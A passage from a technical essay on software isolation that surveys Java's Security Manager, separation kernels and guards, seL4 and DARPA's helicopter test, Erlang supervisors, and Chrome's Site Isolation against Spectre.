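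By contrast, researchers have long recommended isolating cryptographic keys, but no leading cryptography library has adopted a workable way to do it. The heavy slowdown that *ERIM* measured for session keys may help explain why.

### Java's Security Manager

Java's Security Manager was a permission system inside the Java runtime. Its original purpose was to confine applets, small programs that browsers downloaded from web pages and ran. Later versions could give different permissions to different parts of one program, such as a server and its plugins. Java's developers permanently disabled the Security Manager after it had shipped with the language for almost thirty years.

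Before a sensitive operation such as opening a file, the Security Manager checked that all the code in the chain of function calls leading to it had the required permission. Untrusted code therefore couldn't evade a restriction by calling a trusted library, much as the effective ring in Multics stopped a user from misusing a kernel routine. Trusted code could end the check early so that its callers didn't need the permission, but a programmer who did this carelessly could create a confused deputy.

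Java's designers could have relied on capabilities instead. Miller and colleagues quote an influential paper on Java security that warned it might never be possible to trust a simple capability system, because programs can share permissions by exchanging references, without the system's involvement.

Java's Security Manager followed the principle of fail-safe defaults but was hard to use. An administrator who only wanted to limit which files a program could read had to list every other permission that the program and its libraries needed. Its checks also slowed programs down. Java left it off by default for programs started in the ordinary way, and few people turned it on.

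Browser makers dropped support for applets in the 2010s, which removed the main reason for Java's Security Manager. But Java's developers still had to maintain permission checks throughout the standard libraries and consider the Security Manager when adding features. In 2021 they marked it for removal in a proposal called JEP 411, which cited its rare use and the amount of work needed to maintain it. A second proposal, JEP 486, made it impossible to enable from Java 24, released in March 2025. The developers who maintained it could decide to remove it, and too few operators still benefited from it to change that decision.

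Those operators' programs included Elasticsearch, a popular search server that ran with the Security Manager on. In December 2021, three months after Java 17 put the removal plan into effect, a flaw in the logging library Log4j let attackers run their own code on many Java servers. Elastic, which develops Elasticsearch, reported that the Security Manager had prevented this in current versions of the program.

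Java's developers recommend boundaries outside the Java process instead, such as operating system sandboxes and containers, which give a group of processes a restricted view of the machine. These can protect the machine from a server, but they leave the server exposed to its own plugins, so Elastic wrote a new permission system to restrict them. Companies without the resources to build one have to trust their plugins or move them into separate processes, where calls between server and plugin become messages, which are slower.

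## Separation kernels and guards in military and aviation systems

Governments that handle classified information usually start with a separate computer and network for each level of secrecy, which is a stronger boundary than a separate process. An analyst who works with Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret material may have three machines at one desk. To move a file between two of them, she has to carry it on a disc or send it through a trusted device that connects the two networks.

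Each extra security level adds hardware, cabling and administrators, and in an aircraft the extra boxes also take up space, add weight and use electrical power. According to the US National Security Agency's *IA Guidance Executive Summary*, the prospect of saving these resources helped interest developers in operating systems that could process several levels of data on one processor.

Software for safely sharing one machine between security levels had trouble competing with ordinary products. *NetTop 8 Years Later* reports that an NSA center's efforts led to many high-assurance platforms, but that in the 1990s even national security agencies bought cheap Windows workstations, despite repeated warnings about their security. The agencies could still keep the levels apart by giving each its own network.

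### A kernel that imitates separate machines

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) attributes the problems of earlier secure kernels to their attempt to enforce one policy on every program. Such a kernel stops highly classified programs from changing anything at a lower level, because secrets could leak that way. But a print spooler has to read files at all levels, so it runs at the highest and therefore can't delete an Unclassified file after printing it. Designers exempted the spooler from the rule, which made it part of the trusted computing base, but nobody had a precise account of what it needed to do to be safe.

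Rushby started from physically separate machines. Each user would have a private computer with a line to a shared file server, and only the file server would have to enforce the rules about files. A small "separation kernel" could imitate this arrangement on one processor. It would give each component its own memory and allow communication only through a fixed list of channels. The components shouldn't be able to detect that they share a machine, and the kernel needs no rules about secrecy levels.

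His main example is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network:

```
computer -- red -- encryption -- black -- network
              \                 /
               ----- censor ----
```

The red part handles readable data, and the black part handles the network. The black part also needs readable packet headers, so a second channel carries them around the encryption. The red part is too complex to verify and might send user data through this channel, so a small program called a censor checks that whatever passes looks like a legitimate header. Messages can still be hidden in the headers, but a simple censor can reduce this leakage to an acceptable level.

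The UK's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Each component ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. The designers banned direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without the processor's protection checks.

Rushby proposed "cutting" the listed channels to show that no unlisted ones exist. Suppose components A and B communicate through a shared object X. The verifier replaces X with two separate objects, X1 for A and X2 for B. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was their only channel.

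The proof of isolation compares the shared machine with the private machine each component appears to have. For an operation on behalf of red, two conditions must hold:

```
red(after)   = red_operation(red(before))
black(after) = black(before)
```

Here `before` and `after` are states of the whole machine, and `red(...)` and `black(...)` are the parts visible to each component. Red's part must change as it would on red's own machine, and black's part must stay the same. Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation.

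### Guards and data diodes

A cross-domain guard controls what passes between networks at different security levels. The ACCAT Guard, an early example that Rushby discusses, let messages move freely from the lower network to the higher one. In the other direction, a human "Security Watch Officer" had to read each message and decide whether to release it. The designers built the guard on a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so they had to exempt the programs that sent messages down from that rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

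Modern guards automate much of this work. Suppose a Secret network sends an aircraft's position to a less classified one. A typical guard would:

1. receive the message and discard the network headers, which could hide data;
2. check the sender and classification label against the permitted transfers;
3. compare every field with a fixed format, and reject a latitude of 95 degrees, for example;
4. remove fields that the recipient may not see, and search any free text for forbidden terms;
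5. build a new message from the approved values and pass it to separate network software on the other side;
6. record the decision, or hold a doubtful message for a human reviewer.

A guard can check a position report much more thoroughly than a long document, which has many more places to hide data. Even in a position report, a malicious sender could encode a secret in the last digits of the coordinates. Rounding the coordinates leaves less room for this, but also makes the report less useful.

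The guard's code must also be trustworthy. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a guard that used a processor with a formally proven separation kernel in its microcode, the chip's low-level instructions. The designers kept the filtering code separate from the code for startup, auditing and health monitoring so that reviewers could analyze it on its own.

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in one direction only, often an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. It is simpler than a guard and doesn't inspect content. A diode pointing into a Secret network lets documents in and nothing out, but it can also let in malware. A power station may point one outward, so that engineers can read its sensors from outside but attackers can't send commands back through it. The sender gets no acknowledgement, so it has to repeat data or add error-correcting codes.

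One-way communication is harder to guarantee between programs that share a processor, because the receiver may be able to signal back by causing delays that the sender can measure. Sison (2026) describes efforts to prevent this in the verified kernel seL4.

### The certificate that NSA withdrew

In June 2007 the NSA published the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*, which set out its requirements for separation kernels in the most hostile environments. According to Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*, the company's INTEGRITY-178 system was certified against the profile in 2008, and no other product ever was.

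Such an approval can be narrow. NIAP, the US program that oversees these evaluations, issued a later *Common Criteria Certificate* on 31 January 2011 that covers INTEGRITY-178B version 4.2 on one model of circuit board with one type of PowerPC processor. Its assurance level was 6+, on a scale that ends at 7. NSA withdrew the profile later that year.

NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with maintaining assurance, scalability, cost and complexity on commodity platforms. Any change to the product or hardware can make earlier assurance evidence incomplete, and commercial computers change often.

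Competing vendors still disagreed about the withdrawal in 2020, as Aviation Today reported in *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated*. A spokesman for SYSGO, which sells the rival PikeOS, said that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained the certificates since 2011, so any flaws found later remained in the certified versions. Green Hills replied that this was technically correct but irrelevant, because the public vulnerability list had no entries for its INTEGRITY-178 and it updated the system with its customers. Few outsiders can test a specialized product, so an empty list is weaker evidence of its security than it would be for a popular product. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) cites critical vulnerabilities in several commercial microkernels, including INTEGRITY, Green Hills' more general product.

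NSA still called separation kernels a sound choice for critical systems, but it no longer wanted to certify operating systems apart from the systems that contained them. Manufacturers also kept using separation kernels, and in 2020 Green Hills listed the F-35 fighter and the C-130J transport among the aircraft with INTEGRITY-178. So NSA's withdrawal from certification didn't mean that isolation was being abandoned, although new buyers lost an official way to compare products.

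### What the seL4 proofs cover

The first seL4 proof showed that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. Heiser says the work took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, which gives engineers another reason to split software. If one module of size *n* takes *n*² units of work, *k* modules of size *n*/*k* take *k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*. Four modules would then need a quarter of the work. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the separate specifications would almost certainly be longer in total. The kernel is also hard to divide because its functions depend heavily on one another, so the argument applies better to the components that run on top of it.

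Later proofs show that the kernel can stop a component from changing data without permission, learning another component's data, or taking that component's resources. For some processors, another proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Not every proof covers every processor, and so far the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single core.

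According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs also assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. Devices with direct memory access must be absent or behave correctly. The British designers avoided this problem by banning such devices. The proofs don't rule out leaks through timing.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since it completed the first proof in 2009, but it has found defects in every class of unverified code. The release notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) describe a critical flaw that could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm systems, including verified ones. The flaw was in cache handling, which the proofs assume is correct. Another critical flaw let an attacker run code inside the kernel on some x86 systems, but only in unverified configurations.

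### The helicopter test

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software in vehicles under a program called HACMS. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers first had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the quadcopter.

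After 16 months of redesign, the attackers had another six weeks with the quadcopter and could not break in. But that version didn't yet use seL4 and lacked some of the original's navigation features, and the researchers had rewritten much of its software in a language that prevents memory errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a boundary contributes by itself.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, is a better test of that. In 2013 the attackers compromised the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed or diverted it. In the new design, one computer flew the helicopter and another handled the mission. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, the mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One contained the code that communicated with the ground station and the flight computer. The other contained the camera software and the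 Linux system it needed.

The camera was meant to influence the flight. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), it could lock on to a place on the ground and guide the helicopter into an orbit around it. The attackers could deliver a virus through a USB port used for storing flight data.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Two test pilots were on board, according to DARPA. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the project, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Boeing's engineers did most of the redesign, which suggests that companies can use such a kernel without being able to write the proofs themselves.

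The attackers started inside the camera partition, so the flight tested only whether the boundary could contain a compromise. The program also excluded hardware faults and focused on attacks that didn't need physical access. Within those limits, the flight is strong evidence that the boundary worked, because the same helicopter had failed badly before the redesign.

### Merged computers, separate functions

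Older aircraft often had a separate computer for each function. Manufacturers later moved several functions onto shared computers to save weight and power. ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems, separates those functions into partitions. Each partition has its own memory and fixed periods of processor time in a repeating schedule. Partitions exchange data only through channels that the designers configure in advance.

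Suppose a schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and gives 50 to flight displays, 40 to navigation and 10 to a maintenance log. If the log gets stuck in an endless loop, it uses up its 10 milliseconds and the displays still start on time. Fixed periods can leave the processor idle, though, because navigation can't use time left over from the displays.

Certification rules make it expensive to run everything in one partition. DO-178, the main standard for avionics software, assigns software to levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. If the partitions are reliable, a maintenance log needs only the evidence for its own level, rather than the evidence required for the most critical function on the computer.

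The boundary between partitions uses some processor time but saves a great deal of certification work, and the manufacturer gets the savings even if nothing ever fails. The aircraft's operator can't just turn the partitions off, because the approval covers the configuration. This makes the boundary much less likely to be removed under cost pressure than one that only protects against a break-in that might never happen. The partitions were originally meant to contain faults, but the same kernel can also resist attackers. Green Hills says that the version of INTEGRITY-178 that NSA's profile covered also met Level A.

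### Small markets and ways around

The cost of building and proving such systems limits their use. *Separation Kernel*, an undated project description from the high-assurance software company Galois, calls both the unit cost and the cost of writing applications prohibitive. Heiser adds that most successful seL4 systems involved its creators or several graduates of their university. A panel announcement for the seL4 (2026) summit describes a deadlock in which the market won't grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities won't require it until it matures. Cars may offer a larger market, because the Chinese manufacturer NIO has sold models with seL4 since 2024.

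Cross-domain products have a more dependable market because US defense organizations need approval to connect networks at different security levels. Under Defense Department Instruction 8540.01, they choose from products that have passed a security assessment and then obtain authorization for the particular connection. NSA's cross-domain office sets the technical requirements through its Raise the Bar program, which calls for filters that are redundant, always active, independently built and impossible to bypass. NIAP evaluates ordinary commercial products through a separate process, about which the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) raised concerns.

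No filter can examine a message that a person types into another device. In March 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the times of planned air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had accidentally added a journalist to the group. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the details matched information in a classified email and that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending them from his personal phone. Hegseth maintained that he had shared nothing classified, and he had the authority to declassify such information.

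A phone is plainly more convenient than a secure terminal, though the episode doesn't prove that the approved systems were too slow. The officials in the chat got that convenience, but the pilots would have faced most of the danger if the strike times had reached the other side.

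## Erlang's isolated processes and supervisors

Telephone exchanges have to keep working for decades even though their software contains bugs. According to *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003), an exchange typically has less than two hours of downtime in 40 years. Armstrong and his colleagues at the Swedish company Ericsson designed the programming language Erlang for such systems, and assumed that testing would never find every error. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share almost no memory. Processes called supervisors restart the ones that crash. Partitions in an aircraft computer also keep faults from spreading, but a single Erlang program can have hundreds of thousands of processes.

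### How processes and supervisors work

The Erlang runtime, the program that executes Erlang code, normally runs as one operating system process. The runtime, rather than the operating system, creates and manages all the Erlang processes inside it. Armstrong reports that this makes creating a process orders of magnitude faster than in most operating systems.

Each process has its own heap, the area of memory where it keeps its data. Erlang code can't contain a pointer into another process's heap, so the boundary depends on the language and its runtime rather than on the processor. To share data, a process sends a message, and the runtime copies it into the receiver's heap. The sender doesn't wait for an answer, because if it did, a bug in the receiver could block it forever. When a process crashes, the runtime discards its whole heap.

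Erlang makes some exceptions to process isolation for speed. Blocks of binary data larger than 64 bytes stay in a shared area, which is safe because no process can change them. Programs can also keep tables that several processes update, and a faulty process can leave wrong entries there for the others to read.

Erlang gives a process two ways to detect that another has crashed. A link connects two processes so that if one crashes, the other stops too, unless it is set to receive a message instead. A monitor works in only one direction and sends the observing process a message with the reason for the crash.

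Supervisors use links to watch the processes they start, which are called their children. Suppose a supervisor starts a database connection, then a cache that uses the connection, then a web handler that uses the cache. If the cache crashes, what happens next depends on the supervisor's strategy:

- `one_for_one`: only the cache restarts.
- `rest_for_one`: the cache and the web handler restart, because the handler started after the cache.
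- `one_for_all`: all three restart.

A supervisor also has a restart limit, which Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* documentation defines as the maximum number of restarts allowed within a given period. Suppose the limit is 3 restarts in 10 seconds and one child crashes every 2 seconds.

| Time of crash | Restarts needed in the last 10 seconds | What the supervisor does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 1 | Restarts the child |
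| 4 seconds | 2 | Restarts the child |
| 6 seconds | 3 | Restarts the child |
| 8 seconds | 4 | Stops all its children, then itself |

A supervisor can itself be the child of another supervisor, so the failure now passes to the next supervisor up, which either restarts the stopped supervisor or stops as well. If the original child had crashed every 4 seconds instead, no 10-second period would have contained a fourth crash, and the restarts would have continued indefinitely. Limits on different levels multiply, so with 10 restarts allowed on each of two levels, a broken child restarts 100 times before the top supervisor stops.

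### Why restarting often works

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) explains why running the same faulty code again often works. Gray worked at Tandem, which built computers for customers such as banks that needed to avoid outages. He distinguished "Bohrbugs", which recur whenever the program repeats the operation, from "Heisenbugs", which usually disappear on a second attempt. Testing removes most Bohrbugs before release. The remaining bugs tend to occur only in unusual circumstances, such as a full disk or two events in an unlucky order, and those circumstances have often changed by the time the program tries again.

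Gray tested this on the error logs of several dozen systems. Tandem's print spooler consisted of processes that stopped as soon as they detected a fault, after which a partner process retried the operation. Only 1 of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. The spooler was one mature program, and Gray called this the only experiment he had done. He also cited a study of IBM's MVS/XA operating system, in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the faults they handled. That rate is much lower than 131 out of 132, but it still makes the time between failures about four times as long.

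For this to work, a process has to be "fail-fast", meaning it either works correctly or stops. A process that continues after an error may write bad data or send it to other processes. Gray wanted programmers to check all inputs and results. Armstrong preferred that they write code only for the cases they expect and let the runtime stop the process when anything else arrives.

The restarted process has also lost its record of what it was doing, and the crash may have left a database half-updated. Gray solved this by combining restarts with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or are all undone. After a crash, the system undoes the unfinished transactions and starts them again from the original requests.

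Restarting doesn't help with a Bohrbug, because the same input crashes the new process too. It also doesn't help if the bad data is in permanent storage, or if the process has already done something irreversible, such as dispensing cash. Some faulty parts become very slow instead of stopping, so a supervisor that waits for a crash does nothing. Helland argues in *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* that these "gray failures" are putting pressure on fail-fast designs as companies move to cloud computing.

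### The evidence from Ericsson

Erlang's best-known success is the AXD301, a switch for telephone and data networks that Ericsson first delivered in 1998. Enthusiasts often repeat that it was available 99.9999999% of the time, or "nine nines". That allows about 32 milliseconds of downtime a year, so one 30-second outage would use up the allowance for some 950 years.

Armstrong took the figure from a presentation about one customer's 11-node system, and he noted that nobody had documented how it was obtained. Edwin Fine gave a later account on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, answering a question about how so little downtime was possible (Ning, 2011). Fine said he had heard Mats Cronqvist, a member of the AXD301 team, explain the figure at a conference in 2010. According to Fine, British Telecom had claimed it for a 2002 trial that covered five node-years and ended with 14 nodes. Cronqvist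 said the figure didn't represent the AXD301's whole history and was unhappy that Armstrong kept quoting it.

Five node-years are far too few to establish nine nines. Even if the trial had no outages, the true outage rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6 per node-year (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At 30 seconds per outage, that would be 18 seconds of downtime a year, almost 600 times the amount claimed. Availability would still be excellent, at about 99.99994%.

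The definition of downtime for the AXD301 switch was also generous. In the mailing-list thread *clueless performance question*, Ulf Wiger, the switch's chief software architect, described a failure in which a standby unit took over and the affected lines accepted no calls for 15 seconds. The rules of the time would not have counted this as downtime. Wiger also warned against giving Erlang all the credit for the availability of the switch, which had duplicate hardware.

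Ericsson's internal trouble reports are better evidence that the boundaries worked. In one from 2002, a process crashed during a test in which one processor took over another's work. Traffic continued, and the engineers left the fix for a later version because the bug had no obvious effect on calls. In another, from 2003, a process that collected performance measurements crashed because its code had no case for a particular request. This bug looks like a Bohrbug, since the crashes continued until somebody turned the measurements off. The measurement failed and restarting the process didn't help, but isolation kept the crashes from affecting calls.

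Experience with the AXD301 also gives reason to doubt the value of passing failures upward. Wiger found that restarting a failed process often worked, but when it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either. His team therefore built wide, shallow trees of supervisors.

### Microreboots

In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues at Stanford tested small restarts outside Erlang. They divided an internet auction system into components that could restart separately, and kept important data outside them so that a restart didn't destroy it. Restarting one component cured most of the failures that a full reboot cured, in about a tenth of the time and with about a tenth of the lost work.

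With that ratio, a small restart is worth trying even when it will probably fail. If it takes *t* seconds, succeeds with probability *p*, and a full reboot takes 10*t*, then trying it first saves time on average when:

```
t + (1 − p) × 10t < 10t,   which means   p > 0.1
```

So it only has to work more than one time in ten. Candea went further in his doctoral thesis and restarted components at the slightest sign of trouble, without diagnosing the problem. Availability improved even when some alarms were false, and automatic retries could hide the restarts from users.

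### Accidents and attackers

Erlang's processes provide fault isolation but very little security isolation. Fault isolation assumes that nobody is using the code inside a boundary to break out of it, while security isolation has to work when an attacker chooses what that code does next.

For security, Armstrong wanted process names to be impossible to guess, so that a process could send messages only to processes whose names it had received. A name would then have been much like a capability. But Erlang has a built-in function, `processes`, that lists every process in the runtime, and any process can call it and then kill the others. Another function, `halt`, stops the whole runtime. Armstrong counted 14 calls to `processes` and 10 to `halt` in the AXD301's 1.1 million lines of code. He assumed that Ericsson had checked them very carefully, which a company can do for its own code but can't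 rely on when the code comes from an attacker.

He also called each process a protection domain. But all the processes in one runtime normally have the same file and network permissions, so an attacker who can run code in any of them has the permissions of the whole program.

Connected Erlang runtimes identify one another with a shared secret called a cookie, after which each can run any function on the others. An attacker who takes over one machine in such a group can therefore usually take over the rest.

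In April 2025, a flaw in Erlang's SSH server showed the difference between containing crashes and containing attackers. The server, which lets administrators log in remotely, acted on some requests before the user had logged in, so a stranger could run code with all the permissions of the Erlang runtime. The attack didn't have to crash any process, so it gave the supervisors no reason to restart one. In OpenSSH, by contrast, the process that handles users before they log in has almost no permissions.

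Erlang's isolation does not fully contain even accidental faults. Armstrong conceded that a process can harm the others by using too much memory or processor time. Programmers can also call code written in languages such as C, often because Erlang is slow at heavy computation. If they load this code into the runtime, calls are fast, but one memory error can crash every process at once, so a single programmer can compromise the whole program's isolation by adding one library. Running the code as a separate operating system process and exchanging messages with it is safer but slower.

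### Cost pressure and survival

Each AXD301 node could have up to 50,000 connections, and setting up a call took six processes. Keeping even a few processes for every connected call would have required a few hundred thousand, more than the runtime then allowed, and idle processes take up memory. So once a call was connected, the software deleted its processes and stored a record of about 1 kilobyte. It created new processes when the call ended. The designers saved memory by deleting processes while they had little to do, rather than by merging them.

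In February 1998 Ericsson's management banned Erlang from new products, mainly because the company preferred buying software technology to developing it. Ericsson released the language as open source that December, and some of its developers left to start a company that used it. Management objected to the cost of maintaining a language, but losing Erlang would have meant losing its process isolation, among other things.

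The boundary between processes has lasted in existing Erlang programs partly because it is hard to remove. No setting merges all the heaps, so a programmer who wanted shared memory throughout would have to rewrite the program in another language. The company that bears the overhead of copying and extra memory also benefits when a crash affects one call instead of thousands. Crashes are common enough to show up in logs, so the value of isolating them is easier to judge than the value of a boundary against rare break-ins.

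Armstrong suggested that an instant messaging service might use one process per user, and WhatsApp later built such a service in Erlang. In 2012 it reported more than two million simultaneous connections on a single server. When Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014, it had about 450 million users and only a few dozen engineers. This is good evidence that isolation on such a scale is practical, but it doesn't show how many outages the isolation prevented. In 2025, Erlang's maintainers released version 28, and WhatsApp's engineers were still publishing tools for it.

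Most programmers have adopted parts of Erlang's design without adopting the language. In 1973, Carl Hewitt and his colleagues described a similar way of organizing programs, the actor model, in which independent "actors" communicate only through messages. An actor that receives a message can send others, create new actors, or change how it responds to the next one. The model didn't include supervisors. In his discussion of related work, Armstrong credits Gray for the main principles of fault tolerance and doesn't mention Hewitt.

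Akka, a toolkit first released in 2009, brought actors and Erlang-style supervisors to Java and Scala. Programmers could keep their existing libraries, but all the actors in a program share one heap. One actor can send another a reference to data that both can change, so keeping them separate depends largely on programmers following a convention. Armstrong had quoted two Sun Microsystems engineers who thought the only safe way to run several Java applications on one computer was to give each its own operating system process. Ergo Services, a framework for the Go language, copies Erlang's supervisors and restart limits, but Go also lets concurrent tasks share memory.

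Kaleniuk argues in *Making Reliable Distributed Systems in the Absence of Erlang* (2023) that Erlang made itself redundant by proving its principles. That is truer of restarting than of isolation. Companies can automatically restart whole operating system processes or servers, whatever language the code is in, and for many companies that is enough. But when a server handles 10,000 users in one shared heap, a crash interrupts all of them, whereas in Erlang it might interrupt only one.

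## Browser sandboxes and site isolation

A web browser downloads programs from strangers and runs them, often dozens at a time. Most browsers followed the pattern Mosaic set in 1993 and did all of this work in one process. A crash in one page closed every other page, and an attacker who exploited a bug in the code that displays pages could read the user's files or install software. Browser makers have since divided the browser twice, first to protect the computer from web pages and later to protect websites from one another.

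### Chrome's 2008 design

Google released Chrome in 2008, based on the open-source Chromium project. The developers expected attackers to keep finding bugs, because perfect code is almost impossible in such a large project (Chromium Blog, *A new approach to browser security*, 2008).

In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe a design much like OpenSSH's. A privileged process called the browser kernel acts for the user and manages windows, files, saved passwords and cookies (small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to a site). The rendering engine, which turns a page's code into an image on the screen, runs in sandboxed processes called renderers, roughly one per tab. Renderers have to request anything outside the sandbox from the browser kernel.

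The privileged process downloads a site's small icon but has a renderer decode it, because image decoders have a history of security bugs. The renderer returns a plain bitmap.

The developers made exceptions for speed and compatibility. The privileged process still decompressed data from the network, since moving that job would have slowed the browser. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions because existing plug-ins were written to run that way.

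To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took 129 vulnerabilities disclosed in other browsers the previous year and sorted them by where each would have been in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (about 70%) would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox could contain them. The estimate relies on the researchers' judgment, and they didn't test it with attacks on Chrome.

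The sandbox protected the user's files but not the user's accounts on other sites. Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which lets a page read data only from its own origin (the same protocol, host name and port). Chrome relied on the renderer to enforce this policy, so an attacker who took over one renderer could get every site's cookies and all the saved passwords. Barth and colleagues acknowledged this problem but left it out of scope.

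They did so because many pages contain frames from other sites, such as advertisements or payment forms, and rendering engines relied on having all of a page's frames in the same memory. Chrome put sites in different processes where it could, but Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists several exceptions, including frames, most links that users clicked, and new pages once the browser had too many processes. An attacker could embed the victim's site in a frame, and Chrome would usually load it into the attacker's process.

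### How Spectre reads memory

Google's engineers had been working on separate processes for each site for several years when researchers published the Spectre attacks in January 2018. Spectre exploits the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. A hostile page might contain code like this:

```
if (i < list.length)
    y = probe[list[i] × 512]
```

The attack has five steps:

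1. The page runs the code many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor learns to expect that the condition is true.
2. The page supplies a value of `i` far beyond the end of the list. While the processor waits for the list's length to arrive from memory, it guesses that the condition is true and reads whatever byte is at that location. Suppose the byte is 83 and belongs to another site.
3. Still guessing, the processor reads position 83 × 512 of `probe`, which copies that part of `probe` into its fast memory, the cache.
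4. The length arrives, and the processor discards its results. The copy stays in the cache.
5. The page measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible positions in `probe`. Position 83 × 512 is the fastest, so the secret byte is 83.

By repeating this, the page can read much of its process's memory, even though the browser's code contains no bug and the check on `i` is correct.

In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) compare three defenses and find two of them incomplete. Most browser makers first reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages and disabled a shared-memory feature that pages could use as a clock. This disrupted legitimate programs such as the web version of AutoCAD, and attackers could still build other clocks or amplify the time differences. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block dangerous guesses by the processor.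 Some of these changes slowed certain programs by up to 15%, and the changes didn't stop every variant of the attack.

The third defense was to assume that a page could read everything in its own process, and to keep other sites' data out of that process. Once Chrome did this, Google restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes, so part of the overhead of separate processes replaced overhead that Chrome already had. Separate processes can't stop related attacks that cross process boundaries or read the kernel's memory, such as Meltdown. Those require fixes in the operating system or the processor.

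### Site Isolation step by step

Reis and colleagues designed Google's new system, Site Isolation, to defend against two kinds of attacker. A "memory disclosure attacker" can read everything in a renderer's memory, for example with Spectre, but can't change what the renderer does. A "renderer exploit attacker" has found a bug that gives full control of the renderer, and can also send false requests to the privileged process.

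Suppose a user opens a page on news.example that contains a frame from bank.example.

The browser's privileged process works out which site each page belongs to and loads the page in a renderer process reserved for that site. A site includes its subdomains, so mail.bank.example and loans.bank.example can share a process. Separating them would be safer, but up to 13.4% of page loads use an old feature that lets pages on different subdomains of a site interact directly.

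**Frames from other sites.** When a news page embeds a frame from a bank, the frame runs in the bank's process, and the news site's process holds only a placeholder. Messages between the two pages pass through the privileged process. Another process assembles the image, so neither site can read what the other has drawn. Separating the frames was the most disruptive change, because features such as searching the page, printing and reading a page aloud had relied on all the frames being in one process, and engineers had to rewrite them.

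Even when each site runs in its own process, a news page could request the user's bank statement as if it were a picture. The picture would fail to display, but by then the statement would be in the news site's process, where an attacker could read it. Chrome therefore withholds responses from other sites if they contain web pages, JSON or XML, unless the other site permits the request. Pages may still load scripts and images from other sites, because much of the web depends on this.

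Servers often label scripts as web pages by mistake, so Chrome also checks how the response begins. This method blocks less than 1% of responses, whereas trusting the labels would have blocked 20% and broken many sites. In doubtful cases Chrome lets the response through, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default.

**Checks in the privileged process.** The first three steps are enough against a memory disclosure attacker, but a renderer exploit attacker could still claim to be the bank and ask for its cookies. The privileged process records which site each renderer is reserved for, so it can reject the request. It can also shut the renderer down, because an uncompromised renderer would never make such a request.

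Chrome's engineers introduced site isolation gradually. They first isolated browser extensions, a step that affected about 1% of page loads, and then let companies isolate selected sites. In 2018, Chrome 67 isolated all sites by default on desktop computers. The checks against compromised renderers on desktop were ready by Chrome 77, in 2019.

### What Site Isolation costs

Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation over two weeks in October 2018, using reports from Chrome users on Windows. They compared equal groups with and without it.

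| Measure | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renderer processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9% to 13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process did less work. Tabs and frames from the same site can also share a process. When the researchers loaded single pages in an otherwise empty browser, there were fewer chances to share, and memory use rose by as much as 89% for a page that needed ten processes.

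Chrome hides most of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network. That doesn't help when a user presses the back button and the page is already on the computer, so Chrome also keeps a spare process ready. Without the spare, the slowdown at the 25th percentile for such pages would have been 41% instead of 28%.

The engineering also took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Most companies could devote far less effort to dividing a program that already works.

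Some evidence suggests that Site Isolation helped. From 2014 to 2018, people reported 94 bugs in Chrome that let one site read another's pages. Site Isolation blocks that kind of bug by design, apart from some known gaps. Chrome received 9 such reports in the six months before the 2018 launch and 2 in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation also mitigated. The numbers are small, and researchers may have looked less hard for these bugs because they had become less valuable on desktop computers.

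### Partial isolation on phones

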